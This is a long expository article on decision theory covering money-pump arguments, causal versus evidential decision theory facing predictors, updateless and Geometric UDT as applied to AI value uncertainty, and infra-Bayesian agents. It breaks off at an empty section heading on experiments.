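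An agent whose choices are predicted can satisfy independence and still avoid information. Suppose an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor forecasts her final choice. Looking would lead her to take both boxes, as in the transparent version, and would cut her expected winnings from $990,000 to $11,000, so she would pay a good deal to keep the box closed. Sobel cites Brian Skyrms's observation that I. J. Good's theorem about the value of free information fails for EDT. When an agent's own choice is predicted, her refusal of information is therefore poor evidence that she violates independence.

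### Options the agent cannot compare

Money-pump arguments also target agents whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone is choosing between an apple and an orange and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, charging her a penny for the apple would make her prefer the orange. If she still has no preference when the apple costs a penny, she has what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls a preferential gap, and she violates completeness.

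A simple money pump for her starts with the apple. She may swap it for the orange, and then swap the orange for the apple with a penny to pay. Neither swap goes against her preferences, and if she makes both she has paid a penny for the apple she started with. But she could also stop at the orange, so the trader can't count on getting the penny. Gustafsson therefore designed a series of four offers, each of which she receives only if she has refused the ones before it:

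1. Keep the apple and pay one penny.
2. Keep the apple and pay two pennies.
3. Take the orange for free.
4. Take the orange and pay one penny.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the apple for free. Gustafsson works backwards from the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse, since she prefers neither result. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the orange less a penny, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the free orange, so if she is cautious, she takes the orange. At the second offer she is in effect choosing between the orange and the apple less two pennies, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the apple less two pennies, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the apple less one penny, so she pays the penny.

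This argument assumes that she ignores the offers she has already refused. She could instead make it a rule never to choose anything she likes less than an option she turned down earlier. Once she has refused the free orange, she won't pay a penny for it, and once she has refused to pay one penny for the apple, she won't pay two. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer, and she will finish with one of the fruits without paying.

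She gives up much less by following the rule than someone with the Allais preferences gives up by choosing resolutely. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows what is coming and plans for it, the rule only decides between options she can't rank, so she never has to choose something she likes less than another available option. Gustafsson considers a similar proposal and asks what would be irrational about breaking the rule at the last offer, when the free orange is no longer available. Perhaps nothing would be, but an agent who follows the rule doesn't lose any money, so the threat of exploitation gives her no reason to complete her preferences.

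No theorem proves that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that another available strategy beats, though writers on AI safety often claim that "coherence theorems" do. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses, and the money-pump arguments depend on assumptions about how agents treat their past choices. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full independence axiom also assume completeness, but his arguments against the Allais preferences do not, so having incomplete preferences elsewhere wouldn't protect someone with Allais preferences.

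### The adversarial offer

An agent can satisfy all four axioms and still lose money to a predictor. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each to a buyer, who may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him to leave. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

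Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An EDT agent makes this calculation and buys nothing.

A CDT agent regards the contents as already settled. Let p₁ be his probability that the seller expected him to buy the first box, and p₂ his probability that she expected him to buy the second. He values the boxes at

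first box: $3 × (1 − p₁)
second box: $3 × (1 − p₂)

The seller can't have expected him to buy both, so p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is ½ or less. At least one box therefore seems worth $1.50 or more to him, and he buys it, expecting a profit of at least 50 cents. Once he has paid, he can treat his choice as evidence of what the seller predicted, and he concludes that the box is probably empty and that its expected value is only 75 cents.

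Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer. The CDT agent foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Like the sophisticated chooser who paid to cancel the offer of a sure million, he pays to avoid a choice he would otherwise make later, even though his ranking of lotteries satisfies independence. An EDT agent who expected to use CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so CDT's advice on Monday is not to blame.

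The scheme still works if the seller can predict which box the CDT agent will buy with 55% accuracy instead of 75%. She can put $2.10 in the box she predicts he won't buy. He will still buy, since he will value at least one box at $1.05 or more, and on average he will get back about 95 cents for his dollar.

The causal theorist's best reply, from Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices*, is that an option is rational only if it has the highest expected utility at the time of choice, when the agent's probabilities take into account his inclination to choose it. As the buyer leans towards the first box, he becomes more confident that it is empty, and the second looks better. If he leans towards buying nothing, both boxes look full. None of the three options is stable, so Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, and the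 buyer is equally likely to take either box, the buyer makes 50 cents on average. That is more than the EDT agent gets, and the buyer has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday.

This reply depends on the buyer being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who had read a deterministic program's source code could predict everything it did, and they think a decision theory should have advice for such a program. They also describe a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she expects the buyer to choose at random. Schwarz accepts that if the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, the problem has no stable solution. He thinks CDT may then have no advice, but he denies that it ever recommends buying a box.

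Schwarz is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. An agent picks one of three boxes arranged in a circle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. The predictor forecasts which box she will end up with. That box contains nothing, the next one contains $100, and the one before it contains a debt of $100. If she swaps, she can infer that she gave up a debt of $100 for an empty box. If she doesn't, she can infer that the next box contained $100. Either way, swapping looks $40 better than keeping her box, so CDT recommends it. If the predictor never errs, a CDT agent always loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and loses nothing. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor also leaves CDT agents with worse boxes, and denies that their smaller winnings show a mistake. In Gallow's case, however, CDT agents lose money because they choose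 to pay for the swap.

Causal theorists could change their theory instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a buyer who is neutral about risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, considers a related problem from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. Critics say that CDT recommends a risky option in this problem when it would be rational to play it safe. Solomon argues that CDT recommends the risky option only to agents who are neutral about risk. Causal theorists can therefore accept risk aversion and play it safe, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition that playing it safe is rational.

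Others want a theory whose advice doesn't change while the agent is deciding. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory of this kind satisfies the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom.

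## What if an updateless agent starts from the wrong beliefs?

An updateless agent pays Omega because her prior gives the coin an even chance of landing either way. The prior has been accurate in every problem so far, since whoever poses a problem states the probabilities and the agent adopts them. Outside such problems, agents often start with bad probabilities. An updateful agent can correct them as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps judging her policies by the probabilities she started with.

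### Paying Omega every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, which Abram Demski published in 2024, turns counterfactual mugging into a weekly event. Omega tosses a fair coin once. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week for ever. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000 in each week for which it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying in any given week is worth

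½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

The coin lands heads, and she pays. Her prior never changes, so the same calculation applies every week. If she can afford it, she pays forever to benefit a tails world that she has known since the first week isn't real. Demski expects many readers to accept the first few payments but feel foolish by the hundredth. One reader did not feel foolish, and compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The calculation supports that reader, because anyone who makes the first payment on UDT's grounds has no reason to stop later.

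Omega could use a distant binary digit of π instead of the coin. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably give it even odds. If her prior covers mathematics as well as physical events, she keeps paying even after she calculates the digit and knows that the world she is paying to benefit is impossible. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that such an agent may follow a stupid strategy for ever because it was once wrong about mathematics. One commenter on Demski's essay would always pay when Omega uses the coin and never when it uses the digit. A later review of the essay similarly recommends that agents rely on their prior about physics but learn about logic.

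In both cases the agent's prior was at least sensible. Demski also imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. The agent finds herself on Earth, and Omega asks for money. If the lizards offer more than Omega does, under UDT she should refuse. UDT's best-known recommendation, to pay Omega, therefore depends on the prior containing nothing like Lizard World. But an agent that has to learn what sort of world it lives in needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds.

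A commenter replied that updateful agents have the same problem. Someone might start out convinced that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski answered that an updateful agent can at least find evidence against the god, whereas evidence of being on Earth doesn't reduce the weight an updateless agent gives to Lizard World. Another commenter suggested that worlds that reward a policy might cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel.

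### Revising the prior

Open-minded updatelessness is a family of proposals for letting an agent change her prior without updating on everything she sees. Macé, Clifton and Kollin introduced it in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) for agents who have failed to think of some possibility at all. When the agent becomes aware of one, she asks what prior she should have held at the start if she had thought of it. She then follows the policy that is best under that prior, out of those consistent with what she has already done.

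Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. A predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, a sensible predictor will swerve, so she adopts that policy. The predictor dares anyway. It now occurs to Alice that some predictors may be crazy and dare regardless. Let p be the probability she thinks she should have given to this at the start. Then

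always daring: −10 × p
swerving if the predictor dares: −1

and she swerves if p is above 1/10. Seeing the predictor dare makes her think of the crazy type, but she doesn't treat it as evidence that this predictor is crazy. An updateful Alice would swerve whatever p was, because the predictor has already dared.

A sensible predictor can exploit Alice's willingness to change her plan. If it foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can dare so that she thinks of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues define a version of the theory in which she keeps her old plan whenever changing it would let a predictor exploit her this way. They prefer the exploitable version, because in the other one she crashes into every crazy predictor she meets.

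This kind of open-mindedness wouldn't stop the weekly payments to Omega, since the agent knew from the beginning that the coin could land either way. Demski considers a stronger condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs she would have after updating only on what she had observed by some earlier time f(t). The gap may be long, but f(t) must grow without limit, so she eventually takes every observation into account. Suppose the gap is a year. If Omega keeps asking for money because of the same toss, she pays for a year and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, she always pays, because she hasn't yet updated on the latest toss.

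Eventual Learning makes her dynamically inconsistent. Before the single toss, she can foresee that she will stop paying after a year, and she would prefer to bind herself to continue. Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, but argues that this objection isn't decisive, because her preference before the toss is only as good as her prior. Suppose people building an AI system have narrowed their prior to two candidates and can't tell which is right, but the system will be able to. They would want it to update on what it finds, especially if acting on a compromise between the two could be disastrous. Demski argues that people who are still working out what their own prior should be have the same reason to revise it.

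### Puppies and rainbows

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, November 2025) makes the problem precise by replacing uncertainty about priors with uncertainty about values. In its example, people are about to build a superintelligent AI. They know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and they give each hypothesis a 50% chance. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The AI will know which hypothesis is true within three seconds of being switched on. It uses UDT 1.1, so it compares four policies by their expected value under the prior.

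| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each hypothesis cares about both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that, which is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. The system never revises its prior, but it behaves exactly as an updating system would.

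The second column describes what Demski calls nosy neighbours. If people value puppies, they value them equally in the real world and in the world that would have existed if people had valued rainbows. A policy of always making rainbows then scores 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, an average of 100. Making what people value scores 100 or 90, an average of 95. So the system fills the universe with rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies.

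A hypothesis about values can sensibly place value on what happens in a world where it is false. The real world can contain information about that other world, for instance in a detailed simulation of it, and someone's values may depend on what happens there. People who care about patterns in abstract mathematics already have values of this kind. Demski is unwilling to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, since one of them might correctly describe human values.

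### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's solution, Geometric UDT, treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updateful decision theory would recommend. Call this fallback policy π_b. With H₁, H₂ and so on for the hypotheses, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises the product of

E[u | Hᵢ, π] − E[u | Hᵢ, π_b]

over all the hypotheses. Each factor is what one hypothesis gains compared with the fallback. The rule comes from John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. In a variant, the agent raises each factor to the power of the hypothesis's probability.

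A commenter pointed out that the formula must exclude any policy that produces a loss under any hypothesis, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Without that condition, the agent would choose the worst policy in the first column of the table. That policy, making what people don't value, loses 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis, and the product of −100 and −90 is 9,000.

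When both hypotheses are nosy, the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Suppose value is proportional to the share of a universe that the system fills. Using another 1% of either universe for rainbows then adds 1 to the rainbow hypothesis's score and takes 0.9 from the puppy hypothesis's. No trade can raise one score without lowering the other, so both stay at their fallback values. The agent no longer always makes rainbows, but it does no better than an updateful agent.

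Changing one number makes a trade possible. Suppose that filling puppy-world with rainbows is worth 200 to the rainbow hypothesis, while everything else stays the same. The fallback still gives the two hypotheses 100 and 90. The agent could instead fill rainbow-world with puppies and give a share y of puppy-world to rainbows. The gains are then

rainbow hypothesis: 200y − 100
puppy hypothesis: 90 − 90y

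and their product is greatest when y is 3/4.

| Policy | Value if people want rainbows | Value if people want puppies |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 100 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows (UDT) | 300 | 0 |
| The trade (Geometric UDT) | 150 | 112.5 |

The result is better than the fallback under both hypotheses, but it looks perverse from inside either world. People who value puppies would see rainbows across three quarters of their universe, and people who value rainbows would see none. They should approve only if they care about both worlds equally.

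### Whose prior is it?

No policy improves on the trade for one hypothesis without making the other worse off. According to complete class theorems from statistics, such a policy maximises expected utility under some prior, here about 31% for rainbows and 69% for puppies. An ordinary UDT agent with this prior would find rainbows and puppies equally good in puppy-world and prefer puppies in rainbow-world, so she would be content with the trade. Demski calls this a fair prior, as opposed to the agent's honest prior of 50% for each.

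On these grounds *Geometric UDT* counts as compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, unlike the geometric rationality that inspired its name. This holds for a single choice from one set of policies, but the fair prior depends on which policies are available. In the example with nothing to trade, it gives rainbows a probability of about 47%. If rainbows then became more valuable in puppy-world, an agent who kept that prior would always make them. So an agent who uses Geometric UDT in both problems isn't maximising expected utility with a single prior.

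How the agent divides her prior into hypotheses also matters. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, she refuses to pay, because paying lowers her expected utility under heads with no compensating gain under that hypothesis. If both belong to one hypothesis about how Omega behaves, she averages over the two outcomes as usual and pays. A rougher calculation in Demski's earlier essay gives an intermediate answer. The agent has $500, Omega will ask for $100 five times, and she maximises the product of her final wealth on heads and on tails. She pays twice, which leaves her with $300 on heads or $20,500 on tails. But this calculation uses a fallback of $0 on each side. If the fallback were the $500 that an updateful agent would keep, the agent in the example would never pay.

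A reader of *Geometric UDT* defended the original UDT agent, arguing that if both hypotheses about people's values give the two worlds equal weight, it doesn't matter which world is real, and the system should make rainbows because they are easier to produce. Demski agrees if the 50% figures fully describe what people care about. But if they describe uncertainty about what people truly value, always making rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe when people value puppies. Demski adds that Geometric UDT is known to be better by people's true values, whatever those are. That is true compared with updating, at least when there is something to trade, but not compared with UDT, because if people truly value rainbows, always making them scores 200 and the fallback scores 100.

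Geometric UDT guarantees that no hypothesis ends up worse off than it would under updating. In the original example, this lowers expected utility by 5 points according to the honest prior, and expected utility theory gives no reason to accept that loss. The guarantee also doesn't always preserve learning. When both hypotheses are equally nosy, making what people *don't* value also scores 100 or 90, so Geometric UDT is indifferent between that and making what they do value. Demski concedes that the case for having the system adapt to human values assumes that those values are not nosy.

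Opposed hypotheses cause a different problem. Suppose the trading example also includes one hypothesis on which people want as many cats as possible and another on which they want as few as possible. No policy can improve on the fallback under both. Trading between puppies and rainbows doesn't affect the number of cats, so the gain under each new hypothesis is zero, which makes the whole product zero. The fallback's product is also zero, so the agent no longer has a reason to make the trade. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy improves on the fallback under one without doing worse under another, and Demski expects this to be common when machine learning supplies the hypotheses. A possible remedy is to bargain only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but Demski leaves open how to choose one.

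### Bargaining with other agents

Some writers on AI hope that superintelligent systems will avoid conflict with each other because they will be updateless. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues this is unlikely, because an agent that fixes its policy early gains influence over others but has to rely on poor information.

Chicken shows why. A player who waits to see what her opponent does, and swerves if he dares, gives him a reason to dare. She would do better to commit to daring before he settles on a policy, if he is likely to notice and swerve. But he can reason the same way. If each starts out believing that the other will probably swerve, both commit to daring and they crash. Each chose the best policy given their own prior, so neither has made a mistake by UDT's standard.

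Soto argues that an opponent could still exploit an agent who learned everything first and decided afterwards which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything she had learned and the opponent might be able to predict it. If the decision didn't depend on the information, she would be ignoring it. Information doesn't in itself harm an updateless agent, who can learn that her opponent has dared and still do what her policy prescribes. Her difficulty is that she had to choose the policy before she knew much about her opponent.

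Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness doesn't remove this difficulty, though it may help agents find safer partial commitments. Alice's open mind protects her from crazy predictors but loses her a point against sensible ones, so whether she benefits overall depends on how many of each there are. Soto allows that superintelligent systems might discover which kinds of information are usually safe to act on, but he thinks it less than 50% likely that most of them would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

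## Can sets of probabilities handle a predictor?

An updateless agent with a bad prior may follow a bad policy forever, and Demski's remedies revise that prior or divide it among hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel went further in 2020 with infra-Bayesianism, arguing that an agent in a world more complicated than itself shouldn't have a single exact prior. Their agent represents what it can't predict by a set of probability distributions, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

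### A world too big to model

A Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. If one of them is true, the agent's predictions will converge to what actually happens. Learning theorists call this condition realizability, and without it the predictions may not converge. Suppose the world consists of two bits, and the agent's prior gives some probability to 00, 01 and 10 but none to 11. If the world is 11, the agent sees that the first bit is 1 and becomes certain that the second is 0.

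With two bits, the agent could add the missing world to its list. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP that this doesn't work in general, because an agent can only use hypotheses simple enough for it to compute with, and the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents just as complicated. She treats predictors as a special case of this problem. If the agent had an exact model of a predictor that was modelling the agent, it could look up the prediction and do the opposite. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) likewise presents infra-Bayesianism as a theory for agents whose initial hypotheses cannot include the true environment.

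An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed. Suppose the world is an infinite sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The agent represents this hypothesis by the set of all distributions that give it probability 1. The set includes every possible distribution over the odd-numbered bits, so the hypothesis implies nothing about those bits. A Bayesian would need to choose a distribution for the odd-numbered bits too, and even treating each one as a fair coin toss is a definite prediction that could be wrong.

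The agent still has a prior over hypotheses. Write wᵢ for the prior weight of hypothesis i and Cᵢ for its set of distributions. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ wᵢ × (the lowest value of E_P[u | π] for any P in Cᵢ)

The agent averages over the uncertainty it can put numbers on, and assumes the worst about the rest, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

### What is left of independence

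Choosing by the worst case over a set of distributions is an older idea. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which axioms it satisfies. With a finite number of states, their agent values an act f at

J(f) = the lowest value of Σ P(s)·u(f(s)) for any P in C

where C is a closed, convex set of distributions. Convex means that C contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it includes its own boundary.

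Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the agent knows only that between 40% and 60% are red. One ticket pays $100 if she draws a red ball, and another pays $100 if she draws a black one. Taking utility to equal money, each ticket is worth $40 in the worst case, so she is indifferent between them. By the independence axiom, she should also be indifferent between the black ticket and a fair coin toss between the two tickets. But the coin toss gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50 and she prefers it.

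Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and require that an act at least as good as another in every state be at least as good overall. They replace independence with two weaker conditions. Uncertainty aversion means that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Certainty-independence restricts the old axiom to mixtures with an act h that has the same result in every state. For any such h, f is preferred to g exactly when a mixture of f with h is preferred to the same mixture of g with h. For example, an equal mixture of either ticket with a sure $20 is worth $30. The sure sum is worth the same under every distribution in C, so it can't compensate for one ticket's bad case more than the other's.

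This agent therefore violates independence, whereas a UDT 1.1 agent satisfies it. Like Garrabrant's couple, she can prefer a lottery to each of its prizes, but she does so because mixing protects her against her own ignorance.

### Newcomb's problem with an infinite reward

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent considers two environments without assigning probabilities to them. In one, the predictor expects her to take one box and has filled the opaque box. In the other, it expects her to take both and has left the opaque box empty. Worst-case reasoning alone would lead her to take both boxes, because one-boxing might get her nothing and two-boxing gets her at least $1,000.

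Kosoy and Appel change this verdict by supposing that the agent receives an infinite reward whenever her act contradicts the prediction. They call this the Nirvana trick.

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinite reward for a wrong prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be right and takes one box. As Kosoy points out on AXRP, nothing the agent observes will count against the strange supposition that a wrong prediction brings an infinite reward, because a perfect predictor is never wrong.

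Kosoy prefers to think about agents that face the same problem many times. Such an agent has to learn a model of the problem from experience, whereas philosophers usually give the agent a causal diagram. If its prior includes the hypothesis in the table, it will eventually do as well as an agent following UDT. On this account, the agent doesn't need to know which systems in the world run its decision function, which was a major difficulty for FDT.

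### Updating without forgetting the other branch

The agent could choose a whole policy at the start and never update. Kosoy and Appel wanted an update rule that would lead to the same behaviour, and the obvious one fails. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then calls "heads" or "tails". In environment A, she gets 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. In environment B, if the coin lands tails, she gets 0.5 whatever she calls. If it lands heads, she gets 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads. She assigns no probabilities to A and B.

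| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Call what she sees | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The other two policies are no better than the second, so she plans to call tails every time. The coin then lands heads. If she simply updates the distribution for each environment, calling heads is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and calling tails is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. Both calls have a worst case of 0, so she no longer has a reason to follow her plan.

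She has forgotten what her policy would have earned on tails. That was 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in B. If she adds these amounts back and gives heads its original probability of one half, she gets

calling heads: 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 in A, 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 in B
calling tails: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in A, 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 in B

and calling tails has the better worst case, as it did before the toss.

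Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the general rule for finite problems. In place of each distribution, the agent keeps a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a distribution whose total may differ from 1, and b is a number added to its expected value. When she observes an event L, she changes the pair like this:

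m becomes m restricted to L
b becomes b + the value, under m, of the branches that L rules out

She doesn't scale each m back up to 1 separately, so its total still shows how strongly that distribution predicted the observation. If one distribution gave L a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, their totals stay at 0.5 and 0.01. Finally, she rescales the whole set so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1, which doesn't affect how she ranks policies.

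The rule is dynamically consistent because, for each pair, adding b to the value of what can still happen gives the value the whole policy had before the observation. The agent takes the minimum over the same numbers as before, so she reaches the same decision. To calculate b, she needs to know her utility function and what she would have done in the other branches. A Bayesian needs neither to update. If the set contains only one distribution, b adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

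In Hammond's terms, the agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, as resolute choosers do, so she faces the same kind of objection. Suppose that calling heads on heads in environment B pays 0.1 instead of 0. Once the coin has landed heads, calling heads guarantees her at least 0.1, and calling tails might get her nothing. Under the rule she still calls tails, because the policy of calling whatever she sees has a prior worst case of 0.3, below 0.5. A critic asked why she should defer to her earlier self. Defenders answer that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule. They add that learning theorists' guarantees concern performance judged from the prior, so an agent designed to meet them has to remain consistent with it. This gives a designer a reason to adopt the rule, but it's unlikely to persuade Gustafsson, who thinks that branches an agent can no longer reach are irrelevant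 to what is rational.

Updating also weakens what was left of independence. Certainty-independence holds for sets of ordinary distributions, but a sure gain counts for more under a pair with a larger total. So if some distributions gave an observation a higher probability than others did, then after the agent updates on it, adding the same sure gain to two options can change which one she prefers.

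In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails if it predicted that the agent would pay. Her set contains one environment in which Omega has predicted payment and another in which it has predicted refusal. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

paying: $45 if Omega predicted payment, infinite if it predicted refusal
refusing: infinite if Omega predicted payment, $0 if it predicted refusal

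and she plans to pay. If the coin lands heads and she updates each environment in the ordinary way, she refuses, as CDT and EDT agents do. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, she keeps ½ × $100 = $50 from the tails branch of the first environment and nothing from the second. Paying is then worth $50 − ½ × $10 = $45 in the first environment and is still infinite in the second. Refusing still has a worst case of $0, so she pays.

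### Supracontributions

A formalisation from 2025 does without infinite rewards. It measures outcomes by a loss between 0 and 1, which the agent wants to keep low, and represents a contradiction as missing probability. It uses these definitions:

- A contribution on a finite set X assigns each element of X a number from 0 to 1, with a total of at most 1. If the total is less than 1, the shortfall is the probability of a logical contradiction.
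- A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the contribution assigning 0 to everything. If it contains a contribution θ, it also contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ.
- The expected loss under a supracontribution Θ is the highest value of Σ θ(x)·L(x) for any θ in Θ, where L(x) is the loss from outcome x.

Missing probability adds nothing to the sum, so a contradiction counts as having zero loss. As with the infinite reward, a contradiction therefore never makes an outcome bad. One can think of a supracontribution as a fuzzy set of distributions. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest number by which one can multiply it and still get a member of the supracontribution.

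The decision process built from these objects generalises a standard model in machine learning, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the world has a hidden state, the agent's acts affect which state comes next, and the agent sees only some of the results. The generalised version, called a fuzzy supra-POMDP, replaces the probabilities for the next state with a supracontribution. When it is used to model a problem with a perfect predictor, the hidden state records the policy the predictor expects and everything the agent has observed.

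1. Each episode starts with complete ambiguity about which policy the predictor expects.
2. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the rules of the problem determine the probability of each observation.
3. If she departs from the prediction, the next state has the supracontribution whose only member is zero. That branch loses all its probability.
4. When the episode ends, the process returns to the first step with a new prediction.

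In XOR blackmail, suppose the chance of termites is 1%, and set the loss at 1 for termites, 0.001 for paying the $1,000 and 0 for neither. The two policies have these expected losses:

paying: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 if the blackmailer predicted payment, 0 if it predicted refusal
refusing: 0.01 if it predicted payment, 0.01 if it predicted refusal

If the blackmailer predicted refusal, it sends the letter only when there are termites. An agent who then pays contradicts the prediction, so the 1% chance of termites drops out of her calculation, leaving a loss of 0. But she has to judge each option by its worst case, which is a loss of 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so she refuses, like the CDT and FDT agents.

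### Which problems does it solve?

The formalisation ends with a theorem giving a condition, called pseudocausality, under which the best policy for the decision process is also best for the original problem. The theorem applies to problems with finitely many observations and a fixed number of steps, in which the probability of each observation may depend on the agent's policy. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, under any policy that is not optimal, something could happen to the agent that is incompatible with her following π*.

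Suppose the agent faces a pseudocausal problem in an endless series of episodes and discounts each later episode by a factor γ below 1. As γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss she can achieve in the decision process approaches the loss of the best policy in the original problem. Policies that become optimal for the process in this limit also become optimal for the original problem.

The proof depends on repetition. If the agent follows π* in every episode, any wrong prediction that would raise her loss above the optimum has some chance of contradicting what she does. Each such prediction removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining probability. A few of these predictions hardly matter to an agent who cares almost as much about later episodes as about the first, and after many of them, hardly any probability is left to contribute to her loss.

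| Problem | Pseudocausal? | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | Yes | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Yes | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Yes | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, prediction about an empty box | Yes | One box if empty, both if full |
| Transparent boxes, prediction about a full box | No | Both if empty, no preference if full |
| The same with noise | Yes | Both if empty, one if full, given enough episodes |

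In the first transparent version, the predictor leaves the second box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes when she sees that the second is empty. She plans to take only the second box in that case. The predictor would be wrong if it showed her an empty box, so she always finds the box full, takes both and gets $1,001,000. MacAskill's Bomb case has a similar structure if the predictor never errs. An infra-Bayesian agent plans to take Left if she sees a bomb there, so she never sees one.

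In the other transparent version, which MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor fills the second box only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 when she sees that box full. Suppose she plans to leave it. If the predictor wrongly expects her to take both boxes, it will leave the second one empty, and she will never get the chance to prove it wrong. Her plan therefore has the same worst case, $1,000, as a plan to take both boxes whatever she sees. She may learn to expect an empty box and collect $1,000 in every episode, although she could have had a million.

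Adding a little noise solves the problem. Suppose that when the predictor expects her to take both boxes, it still fills the second box with probability ε. She then sometimes sees a full box and can contradict the prediction by leaving the $1,000. This doesn't change the worst case in a single episode, but if the predictor is always wrong about her, only a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of the probability remains after n episodes. With ε at 1%, that is about 37% after 100 episodes and less than 1% after 500. If she expects enough episodes, her best policy is to leave the $1,000 whenever the box is full.

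Kosoy suggests two ways to handle the version without noise. One is to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which greatly complicates the mathematics. The other is for the agent to add the noise herself by sometimes departing from her intended action, as learning algorithms often do to explore. Kosoy calls both a little hacky. One could also accept the limitation. An agent who learns has to abandon a hypothesis when she sees something it rules out, so she can't be relied on to follow the plan that was best under that hypothesis for such an observation.

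### Experiments with learning agents

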